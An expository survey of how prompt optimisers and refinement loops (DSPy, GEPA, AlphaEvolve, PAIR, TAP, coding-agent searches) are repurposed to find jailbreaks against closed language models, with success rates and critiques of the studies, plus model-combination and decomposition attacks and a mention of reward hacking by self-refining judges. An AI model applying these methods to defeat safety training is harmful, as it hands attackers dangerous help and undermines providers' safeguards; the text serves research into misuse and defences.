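# Refinement loops with an attacker's own reward: how they are turned on closed AI models and how providers can respond

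## How a refinement loop works and who sets its goal

A refinement loop is a procedure that improves a text by trial and error. A program proposes a version, scores it, and uses the score to propose the next one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do most of the proposing and often the scoring. The loop changes the text but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction and uses "inference refinement" for methods that improve a model's output in use without changing its weights.

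People use refinement loops to polish essays, speed up code and find mathematical constructions. The scoring function defines what counts as better, so whoever supplies it sets the goal. The rest of the software runs the same way whether the score measures the quality of an essay or the damage a message does.

### Closed models, refusals and jailbreaks

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. Outsiders use these closed models through an app or an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets a program send text to the model and receive text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it.

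After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text, including a recipe for a poison. Developers therefore add safety training, in which they train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it tends to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. This tendency is statistical, and no line of code inside the model enforces it, so the model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Many providers put separate filters around the model for this reason.

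A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider plants text that makes the system act against its user.

### One harmless loop, step by step

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran a simple refinement loop in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They took 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications and gave one language model two roles, author and judge, each with its own instructions. Both roles had the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style.

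In each of five rounds, the judge read the current essay, marked it from 1 to 10 on every item and overall, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and suggested changes. The author then received the essay with the marks and comments and wrote a new version for the next round. The judge stood in for human readers, who are slow and expensive. But when GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge's marks drifted away from those of human graders, a failure that researchers call reward hacking.

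The author in this loop both decides what to change and writes the text that the judge marks. In other loops, separate models do these two jobs. Suppose a school wants a standing instruction that makes a chatbot write good essays on any topic. One model, the proposer, writes a candidate instruction. The chatbot, which is the target, writes an essay under that instruction, and the judge marks the essay. The proposer sees the marks and rewords the instruction. It can change only the text that the chatbot reads, not the essay or the chatbot itself. Someone who rents access to a closed model is in the same position.

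### What users could supply as the score

The essay loop derives from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used one model to write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, with a separate prompt for each step. The method required no training, and the loop ran for at most four rounds. The user set the goal through the criticism prompt, which contained examples of useful feedback for the task. A numerical score was optional.

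Across seven tasks, the method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. Evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its one-shot replies by 74.6% to 25.4%. On mathematics problems, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this failure to the criticism step, where, in 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT responded that everything looked good. When an outside source could tell the model that its answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points. Specific feedback also worked better than vague feedback. On a task of rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific criticism, 31.2 with generic criticism and 0 with none. Much of a loop's power therefore comes from the scoring, which the user controls.

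DSPy, a programming framework, made the score a setting that the programmer supplies. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that takes a program made of model calls, a few example inputs and a metric, then searches for prompts and worked examples that raise the metric. (It can also retrain small models, which goes beyond a refinement loop as defined above.) The metric can be as simple as an exact match with the right answer, or it can be a DSPy program that weighs several concerns. According to DSPy's current documentation, *Metrics and evaluation*, the metric can be any function that accepts a reference example and a prediction and returns a score, including one that uses a language model as judge, so the programmer is free to choose what the score measures.

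A proposer that sees only a score can tell that a candidate failed, but not why. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) lets the user return written feedback with the score, such as a compiler's error message or the rubric items that an answer missed. A language model reads the current prompt, the record of what the system did, the score and the feedback, and rewrites the prompt. Because GEPA changes only prompts, it works on models whose weights the user cannot access. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, from 53.0 to 65.2 across six benchmarks.

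Agrawal and colleagues also tested GEPA on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GEPA, which changes only the prompts, scored about six points higher on average than a reinforcement-learning method that retrained the model's weights, and it needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs. Prompts tuned entirely on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points with no further adjustment. A user can therefore do some of the searching on a model they own before sending any queries to the closed model.

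Evolutionary coding agents apply the idea to programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that keeps a population of programs, has language models suggest edits to the better ones, runs the results and builds on those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method for that case in 56 years. The user supplies a function that gives each program one or more scores, and the system tries to raise them. A language model can grade properties that are hard to measure with code, such as a program's simplicity.

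Choosing the loop's score is not easy, even for someone free to choose any score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare each one. They also found that it sometimes struggled when the score was not smooth enough to improve in small steps. By contrast, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which looks at how people work with the same system, reports that subject experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions.

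Google opened AlphaEvolve, now a commercial service, to all its cloud customers in July 2026. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explained that the customer's own software fetches candidate programs from the service, scores them with an evaluator that can run anywhere, and sends the scores back. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer is responsible for designing and building that evaluator. Google holds the candidate programs, so it has some view of the search, but it can run the whole search without seeing the code that defines success.

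*optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the most general version so far, which is not limited to code or prompts. It accepts any artifact that can be written as a string of text, from an image file to the design of an AI agent, and any evaluator that returns a score. Written diagnostics are optional, but in tests across three domains the search converged four to six times faster with them than with scores alone. A user who cannot write a first version can describe the goal in plain language and have the model draft one.

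### The loop as an optimisation problem

These systems differ in their engineering, but one expression covers them. The loop tries to

maximise J(x, M(s, x)) over s.

Here x is the task, for instance an essay topic, and s is the text that the loop can change, such as a standing instruction. M is the target, and M(s, x) is what it writes given s and x. The loop does not change M's weights. J is the judge, which returns a number, higher for better. It takes both x and the answer because the quality of an answer depends on the task. If the user wants one s that serves many tasks, the loop averages J over those tasks. If the loop edits the finished product itself, as AlphaEvolve does with code, there is no M and the judge scores s directly.

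Nasr and colleagues described much the same structure in adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence they meet. They argued that most of these attacks repeat four steps: propose, score, select and update. GEPA, a tool for improving prompts, closely follows the same steps. A model proposes a reworded prompt, and the metric scores it on a small batch of tasks. If the new prompt scores higher than its parent, GEPA adds it to the pool of prompts that the next proposal draws on.

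The rule for choosing which prompt to build on matters a good deal. Agrawal and colleagues compared such rules while holding the rest of GEPA fixed. On four tasks, always choosing the current best prompt gained 6 points over the starting prompts, while sampling from all the prompts that did best on at least one example gained 12. The first rule tended to settle on one early success and use the rest of its budget failing to improve it.

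Nasr and colleagues filled in the four steps in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate from the target's internals which changes of wording would raise the score. They need the weights, and the researchers still consider them unreliable against language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains the proposer on its successes. The proposer's weights change, so this is not strictly a refinement loop, although the target stays fixed.
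- Search methods alter candidates and keep the promising ones. The version in the study was a genetic algorithm with a language model suggesting the mutations, a close relative of GEPA and AlphaEvolve.
- Human red-teamers, over 500 of them in an online competition, did the same work by ingenuity.

Attacks from this set succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences. Search is the most natural method for someone outside a closed model, because it needs only the model's answers.

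### Two misuses

An attacker can use the loop to get past a model's refusals. The task x is a request that the target declines, s is the text around it, and J is high when the answer contains the forbidden help. The loop searches over inputs and, if it succeeds, finds a jailbreak. As with ordinary prompts, the attacker may look for an s that works on a single request or one that works on many.

In the other misuse, the loop refines an output and needs no jailbreak. The attacker asks for something the model writes without objection, perhaps a product review or a message to a stranger, and keeps asking for improvements. The harm comes from J, which might measure how many readers comply with the message, or whether a detector flags the text as machine-written. Each request can look like ordinary editing, so safety training, which responds to how a request and its answer look, has little to act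 on.

Evidence for this second danger is thinner. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which a loop rewrote tweets to win more engagement, and the tweets grew more toxic. The readers were simulated and the toxicity was a side effect, so the experiment was not an attack. But it suggests that refining a text to raise its score can make the text harmful even when the score doesn't measure harm.

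### What the attacker has and lacks

In both cases the attacker is a customer who pays for queries and sees only what the API returns. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full access to the model's internals, answers plus the scores the model assigns to possible words, and answers alone. Someone attacking a closed model normally gets only answers, or answers and scores if the API exposes probabilities. They also cannot see the provider's hidden instructions and filters. For this attacker, M is the entire service, including the filters, and a refusal may come from any part of it.

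The attacker controls the proposer and the judge. Either can be an open-weight model on a private machine, a short script or a person. The target's provider cannot inspect them, retrain them or switch them off. It sees the requests and its own answers but never J, so it has to infer the goal from the traffic. A provider sees the proposer's or judge's part of the loop only if the attacker rents a closed model from it for that role.

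Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources and knowledge of how the defence works. Security researchers usually make this assumption because they want to know whether a defence holds at all. A provider also needs to know what breaking it would cost, so the expression above needs a query budget B, the maximum number of times the loop may call M. Each call costs the attacker money and passes through the provider's systems.

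## Replacing a benign goal with a harmful one

An ordinary optimiser needs little change to work against a model. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by inverting the score in their own tool, GEPA, so that it searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, fail at competition mathematics. The instruction had to keep everything the model needed for the task and could not contradict the task. Using problems from 2022 to 2024, GEPA produced an instruction padded with irrelevant trivia. On 30 problems from 2025, with five attempts at each, the model's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%.

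Much of that drop came from a formatting mistake. The instruction showed how to format the final answer, and in most responses the model copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. GPT-5 Mini may have reasoned about as well as before. But GEPA found this weakness without being directed to it, because the score rewarded failure.

Security researchers have used OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, in a similar way. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents against prompt injection and tests it using OpenEvolve as the attacker. OpenEvolve normally evolves programs, but here it evolved the planted text. A scorer ran the defended agent and gave its behaviour a numerical score, up to 200 times per case.

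### Three optimisers and a danger score

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used three optimisers that come with DSPy to try to get forbidden help out of a model, which neither experiment above attempted. They collected 150 harmful requests, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench, both public benchmarks. The loop could change only the system prompt, the standing instruction that an API customer writes and the model reads before each request.

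GPT-5.1, acting as judge, read each request with the target's answer and gave a danger score from 0 to 1. A clear refusal scored about 0, practically useful help towards a harmful goal scored 0.6 or more, and detailed or step-by-step help scored at least 0.9. The optimisers had to raise the average score over the requests. The expression is still J(x, M(s, x)), but J now measures danger instead of quality.

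The three optimisers search differently. MIPROv2 looks for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. GEPA has a language model rewrite the instruction after reading what went wrong. SIMBA revises the prompt over a few steps, each based on a small batch of requests. Shamsi and colleagues ran all three against two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, and two closed ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the mean danger scores:

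| Target | Baseline | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised every model's score, and SIMBA always raised it most. Qwen3 8B went from refusing nearly everything to giving answers that the judge rated, on average, as clearly harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with the lowest score, but still more than seven times its baseline. For each model, Shamsi and colleagues give an example of a refusal that turned into detailed help.

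A mean score doesn't show how many requests succeeded. Qwen3 8B's mean of 0.792 is possible only if at least 48% of its answers scored 0.6 or more, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean of 0.347 is consistent with any share of such answers from 0% to 58%. Claude's score could come from many vague, half-helpful answers or from a minority of very dangerous ones, which would worry a provider much more.

### Weak points in the measurement

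The biggest problem is that GPT-5.1's score served both as the search's objective and as the measure of its success. Shamsi and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family than the targets to avoid bias towards models in its own family, but that doesn't make the judge independent of the search. If GPT-5.1 overrates some style of answer, the optimisers will drift towards prompts that produce it, and the final score will overstate the danger. A second judge that played no part in the search would have distinguished this drift from a real increase in danger.

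The researchers read a random sample of 25 requests and answers and agreed with the judge's scores. But there were 16 conditions (four targets, each under a baseline and three optimised prompts), so the sample averages fewer than two answers per condition. Even with perfect agreement on all 25, the judge's error rate could be as high as about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. The researchers also saw the judge's score next to each answer, which makes agreement easier.

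The comparison between optimisers is weaker still. MIPROv2 ran at its "medium" preset, GEPA at its "light" preset, and SIMBA for up to four steps. The set-up does not equalise the number of calls to the target, so an optimiser may have scored higher because it made more calls. Shamsi and colleagues report a consistent order, with SIMBA first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, but in their table MIPROv2 beat GEPA by a wide margin on two of the four models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick. On Gemini 2.5 Pro the two differ by 0.03, which is within the noise, since a mean of 150 scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of up to 0.04. The study also used a single random seed.

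Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.645 before any optimisation, the worst baseline of the four models, although the paper credits the closed models with stronger baseline safety. The baseline prompt already told each model to always answer, so this score doesn't describe Gemini with its ordinary instructions. The high baseline also meant that the score could rise by at most 0.355. SIMBA raised it by only 0.129, but that is 36% of the possible increase, compared with 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's small rise is therefore poor evidence that it resists optimisation.

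Two controls are missing. The first would repeat the requests under the baseline prompt, using as many calls as the search did, since a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. The second would test the winning prompts on requests not used in the search, as Agrawal and colleagues did with the 2025 mathematics problems. Shamsi and colleagues describe no such set. An attacker with one request in mind doesn't need a prompt that works on others, but a provider needs to know whether a discovered prompt works on a whole class of requests.

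Most of these flaws affect the size of the gains and the ranking of the tools. Only an extremely inaccurate judge could by itself account for Qwen3 8B's rise from 0.090 to 0.792. The study provides good evidence that unmodified optimisers can gradually overcome a lightly defended model's safeguards. The evidence for closed models is only suggestive, and all four targets date from 2025.

### Why the optimiser offers no place for a refusal

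Refusals come from a model that reads a request, while the optimiser around the models mostly stores candidates, compares their scores and picks one to build on. It treats an essay mark of 0.8 and a danger score of 0.8 the same way. To block the harmful use, the software would have to detect what the score measures, and the user's metric can hide that, for example by fetching the score from another computer.

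Even someone who can read the metric may not be able to tell its purpose. A company that wants a system prompt to make its chatbot safer can use the same 150 requests, judge and optimiser as the attacker, changing only the objective so that it maximises 1 − J instead of J.

Any of the three models could still refuse, but the attacker chooses two of them. A safety-trained proposer might refuse because it reads the failed attempts and has to improve on them. A judge might refuse too, although safety teams constantly ask models to grade harmful answers and couldn't use a judge that refused. The attacker can replace either one with an unrestricted model, so only the target's refusals are unavoidable. Shamsi and colleagues did not need unrestricted models. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to propose the changes for GEPA and GPT-5.1 to judge the answers, and the paper mentions no refusals by either.

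Refusals by the best proposers could still set back an attacker who has to use a weaker one, though the attacker may lose much of the gain or very little, depending on the task. Agrawal and colleagues compared a strong proposer with a cheap one in their work on optimize_anything, the general-purpose successor to GEPA. On competition mathematics, prompts from GPT-5.1 raised accuracy from 46.7% to 60.0%, while prompts from the much smaller GPT-5-nano raised it only to 50.0%. On a geometry problem, packing circles into a space, GPT-5-nano came within 5% of the stronger model's result for $0.50 instead of $6.

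### Combining models that are each safe

An attacker who can combine models can also misuse them without a jailbreak. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker with two models that are safe for different reasons. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available, could do the harmful task but refuses. A weaker open model seldom refuses but lacks the skill. The attacker gives the frontier model the hard, harmless part of the job, which it does as its developer intended, and gives the weaker model the easy, harmful part.

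The first experiment used 300 test cases in which the goal was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the frontier model, never succeeded alone, and Llama 2 70B, an open model, succeeded in at most 3.3% of cases. Together they succeeded in 42.7%. Jones and colleagues also had each model do every part of a divided task by itself. Llama's 3.3% comes from that test, so dividing the task does not explain the higher combined rate.

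No other pair in this experiment gained as much. Mistral 7B, another open model, already succeeded in 24.3% of cases on its own and in 49.7% with Claude 3 Opus. Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25.3% to 31.3%. The gain from adding a frontier model depends on what the attacker's own model can already do.

Some tasks have no obvious harmless part. For these, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent related but harmless tasks, which the frontier model solved. The weak model then used the solutions as examples. On 130 requests for hacking scripts, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with help from Claude 3 Opus.

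GPT-4 judged the code and the scripts, so the earlier worry about automatic judges applies here too, though less strongly, because the attacker never used GPT-4's verdicts to improve anything. In a separate test with explicit images, the researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one. Combinations did better there too, for instance by 30% to 2% on scenes in unrealistic settings.

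Another experiment tested tweets meant to lower a reader's opinion of a politician. The improvement from combining Claude 3 Opus with Mistral 7B grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to work on two readers at once. But GPT-4 simulated the readers, using the histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation, so the results reflect GPT-4's predictions, which may be far from how people react.

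The attacker in each of these attacks followed a fixed plan and did not use a refinement loop. Jones and colleagues called their figures a lower bound and expected later attackers to query the frontier model and adjust the next query based on the output, as a loop does. They also did not try hard to jailbreak the frontier models, so they could not conclude that combining models works better than jailbreaking.

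*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measured how much a strong model helps an attacker who already has weaker ones, using difficult biology and cybersecurity questions that frontier models consistently refuse. Splitting the questions into harmless parts helped the attacker more than leading jailbreaks did. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) reports that larger models can be more harmful under the same splitting procedure, because their partial answers are more complete and fit together better. If that holds generally, making a model more helpful on innocent questions also makes it more useful to attackers who split up their requests.

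Training a model to refuse more is a poor remedy. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that ordinary users send the same partial requests as attackers, and a safeguard that checks one request at a time cannot tell the two groups apart. Blocking these requests also denies help to ordinary users, though allowing them may give an attacker missing information.

### What the makers of optimisers could do

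If neither the target nor the optimiser can reliably detect the goal, the people who write optimisers could have the software scan the metric for signs of a harmful objective, or run a safety classifier on each candidate. Such a check might stop someone experimenting on impulse, but it would do little against someone who has already written a scoring function for harm, because that person can find the check in the source code and delete it.

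The software is also easy to replace. Agrawal and colleagues set out the core loop of optimize_anything in 14 lines of pseudocode, and OpenEvolve shows that outsiders can rebuild a private system from its published description. Price is no barrier either, since the complete optimisation runs for optimize_anything cost between $1 and about $145, mostly for evaluating candidates. Expertise is scarcer. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the best results relied on diagnostics designed by experts, such as compiler errors and performance traces. An attacker needs equally informative feedback on a harmful task, which a library cannot supply by default.

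Strict limits would also hinder defenders. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) used DSPy to tune a detector on a dataset with 666 jailbreaks, and a filter that blocked jailbreak text would have rejected the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve run that tried about 2,500 designs for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The *AttriGuard* test needed an optimiser that would attack at full strength.

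Hosting an optimiser gives its owner more control. Google, for instance, can close an AlphaEvolve customer's account. But Google doesn't necessarily see the customer's scoring code, and a customer who loses access can switch to an open-source tool.

Developers can at least say how people might misuse their tools, but their papers fall short on this. The main text of the GEPA paper has no ethics statement, even though it includes the inverted-score experiment and recommends adversarial search for red teaming. The optimize_anything paper lists five limitations, including cost and the need for expertise, but none concerns misuse.

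Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) do include an ethics statement in *GEPA-Curator*, an extension of GEPA with some of the same authors. They call the potential harms "indirect": someone might misuse the stronger agents that the method produces, or deploy them in risky settings without supervision. They advise human oversight, monitoring and controls, which users would have to provide. Shamsi and colleagues had already used GEPA itself to optimize for a harmful score, a more direct misuse that the statement leaves out.

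The papers on attacks discuss misuse more openly. Shamsi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use their technique, but defend publishing it by arguing that openness improves safety. They call for access controls and monitoring when such methods are used in practice. Jones and colleagues argue that secrecy rarely stops attackers from finding a flaw. They shared their findings with frontier laboratories and published only comparatively weak ways of combining models.

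Developers of optimisers could borrow that practice. Before a release, they could run their tool against current models with a harmful score, as Agrawal and colleagues did with a harmless one, and send the results to the affected providers. Providers would then learn how many calls a successful search takes and what its traffic looks like before an attacker runs the same search, though this would not restrain anyone who downloads the code.

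## Automated search for jailbreaks

Security researchers wrote loops to find jailbreaks well before anyone used DSPy's optimisers against refusals. They call such a search automated red teaming when they run it to help a developer. The main designs differ in what the program changes between attempts: a single prompt, a collection of prompts, the weights of the model that writes them, or the code of the attack.

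### One conversation at a time

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which works much like the essay loop. It needs a harmful request, an attacker model that acts as proposer, a target and a judge. In each cycle the attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer contains the forbidden help. If it does, the search stops. Otherwise the program adds the prompt, the answer and the verdict to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

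The attacker can draw on every earlier attempt but sends each prompt to the target without any history, so the provider receives a series of separate one-message conversations.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 copies of their method, PAIR, in parallel for up to three cycles each, which capped the search at 90 calls to the target per request. Successful searches took between 10 and 56 calls on average, depending on the target, compared with about 256,000 for an earlier method that calculates gradients from the target's weights. PAIR jailbroke GPT-4 on 48 of 100 requests and Claude 2 on none, but both models are now several generations old.

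### A pruned tree

PAIR follows each line of attack without comparing it to the others. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) adds that comparison in a method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). TAP takes the same inputs as PAIR, but its attacker writes several variations of each surviving prompt. The judge discards any variation that no longer makes the original request. The program sends the rest to the target, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 10. The search ends if an answer scores 10. Otherwise, the best-scoring prompts go on to the next round, until the search reaches its maximum depth.

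Mehrotra and colleagues allowed four variations per prompt and kept up to ten prompts per round for up to ten rounds, a maximum of 340 calls per request. The searches usually ended much sooner. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with 22.5 calls on average. Without branching it succeeded on 48%, even though the researchers repeated the search 40 times to compensate for its smaller size. Without early pruning it succeeded on 72% but needed 55.4 calls on average, partly because off-topic prompts crowded out better ones.

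The early pruning also reduces the number of failed attempts a provider can observe, because the attacker discards weak prompts on their own machine.

### Evolving populations

PAIR and TAP stop at the first success, which suits an attacker with a single request. Someone who wants to map a model's weaknesses needs many different successes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes Rainbow Teaming, which stores prompts in a grid, with one axis for the type of harm and another for the style of attack. In each cycle, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to fit a particular cell, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the new prompt should replace the one in that cell.

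The feedback can also be a number. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a refusal scores 0 and a harmful, relevant answer scores 1, with partial successes scored in between. A prompt that has not fully worked can therefore be used to produce one that does. *Evolving Jailbreaks* (2026) also uses a language model to combine two earlier prompts into a new attack, whereas older genetic algorithms cut and spliced the text at random.

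These searches have no natural end, so the researcher fixes the number of rounds or calls, such as the 200 tries per case in the *AttriGuard* test. *NAAMSE* (2026) compared three versions of an evolutionary search over ten rounds. Rewriting alone stopped improving at middling scores, and using a stock of existing prompts without rewriting them also failed. Combining the two did best, but the comparison used one starting prompt and one random seed, so it is weak evidence for any particular method.

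### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

In a typical cycle of reinforcement learning, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target answers them, and a judge assigns rewards based on the answers. Training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the successful ones, and ends when the computing budget runs out or progress stops. Most calls to the target therefore happen during training, before the attack, and the trained model may need only a few more for each new request.

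The judge can reward almost any goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports a method that works even for goals not included in training. The researchers started with a safety-trained model instead of an uncensored one, and it still became an effective attacker. A proposer's refusals therefore do little to stop anyone who can retrain it.

A target that resists nearly every prompt is a bigger problem for the attacker, which learns from differences in reward within a batch and so learns nothing when every prompt fails. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) gives this as the reason existing methods cannot train an attacker directly against the most robust frontier models. The paper is about prompt injection, but the same problem arises with jailbreaks.

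OpenAI avoids starting from zero by training attackers and defenders together. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built from GPT-5.5 that trains against a varied population of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new weaknesses. During an attack, it can send drafts to the defender, read the results and revise. It submits a final version when it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time.

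Most of this training concerned prompt injection. For the jailbreak tasks, the judge scored how close an answer came to the most harmful one possible. The system rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and asked only for something like a translation, because the answer would give the user no new information.

An outsider would struggle to copy GPT-Red's training, which used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red also often had access to the probabilities the defender assigned to its words and a full record of the defender's actions, and an API may provide neither.

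### Coding agents that rewrite the attack

In all these designs, a person writes the search procedure and the program uses it to look for prompts. In 2026, several groups had a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, revise the procedure. The agent receives one or more attack programs and a script that scores them. In each cycle, it reads the results so far, changes the code and runs it, and the system keeps the new version if the score improves.

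*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write complete attack systems. In each generation it tested several new systems on a small set of requests and added only the best to an archive that the next generation built on. Within two to six generations, it produced systems that succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3 8B, all small open models.

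The researchers then ran the finished systems against closed models without further tuning. The systems succeeded on 100% of requests against GPT-5.1, 88% against GPT-5.2 and 60% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the paper gives 48% in its table and 44% in its text. The researchers designed the systems on local copies of open models, so the closed models' providers could not have seen that work.

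The automated design mattered less than the headline figure of 100% suggests. X-Teaming, an earlier attack, had already reached 95.5% against GPT-5.1, and its 67.9% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than AgenticRed's result. Yuan and colleagues took the figures for older attacks from another paper, so the conditions may differ. The agent also depended on its two initial systems. When the researchers removed the stronger one, the agent stopped improving after the second generation.

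*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) runs the search directly against closed models through their APIs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a single file that holds the whole attack strategy. Each version runs for five minutes, and three judges from different companies vote on every answer. Success rate makes up 60% of the agent's score, and the rest depends on variety and coverage of different harms and targets. The system keeps an edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the previous version.

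Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft made one run of 36 cycles against four moderately robust models and another of 150 cycles against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. Together the runs cost $116 and took about 15 hours. The researchers collected 200 successful prompts from each run and tried them on other models. The set from the first run succeeded 40% of the time on five models that neither run had used, 17 percentage points more than the best existing set of prompts. However, this compares only fixed sets of prompts, because the researchers did not run TAP or another adaptive search against the same models.

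Success rates on the strongest models were much lower. The prompts from the second run succeeded 12.2% of the time on GPT-5.4, 26.8% on o4-mini and 8.5% on GPT-5.2. The techniques supplied at the start had stalled at 1–2%, and the agent reached these rates only after it restructured the program.

A separate experiment on GPT-4.1 tested whether the agent's freedom to rewrite code mattered. Over the last 13 of 30 cycles, an agent that could only adjust numerical settings averaged 46% success. One that could also add new prompt templates averaged 64%, and one that could change anything in the file averaged 79%. Each figure comes from one run on one target, but the gaps are large.

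*Claudini* (2026) reports a similar loop for attacks that use gradients. The loop requires the target's weights, so it can't run directly on a closed model. The agent had a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget for each test, and it made about 100 attempts per run. Its best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 dangerous requests against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 47.5%. The agent mostly recombined published ideas.

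Claudini could still help an attacker target a closed model if the provider uses an open-weight classifier as its filter, because the attacker could test attacks on a private copy of that filter. The attack would also have to work on the model behind the filter.

The strongest recent results come from Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*. They converted 47 published attacks into programs with a common format and had a coding agent revise them, combine them in pairs and invent new ones. In the final test, an agent could use any of the evolved programs but could call the target only ten times per request. It succeeded on 100% of 50 harmful requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash.

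Those ten calls do not include the work of building the programs. Ma and colleagues evaluated 72 candidates on 50 other requests and four development models, for a total of at least 14,400 attack runs. One of the four models was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the programs had evolved against a relative of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who obtains the finished programs does not have to repeat this work, and most of the earlier traffic need not have gone to the provider under attack.

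### How recent closed models fare

A much larger study found far lower success rates. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1) on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Uncensored open models running on local machines wrote the attacks, so a refusal by the attacking model could not be mistaken for robustness in the target.

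Besides TAP and PAIR, Franco used a persuasion attack, which rewords a request once without any feedback, and a set of fixed transformations such as encoding the text. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
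| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR figures cover only some of the requests, and Franco abandoned PAIR on Fable 5.1 because of its cost. The fixed transformations had almost no effect in nearly 47,000 attempts per model. The searches that adapt to the target's answers did best on every model, though a single rewording came close on Fable 5.1.

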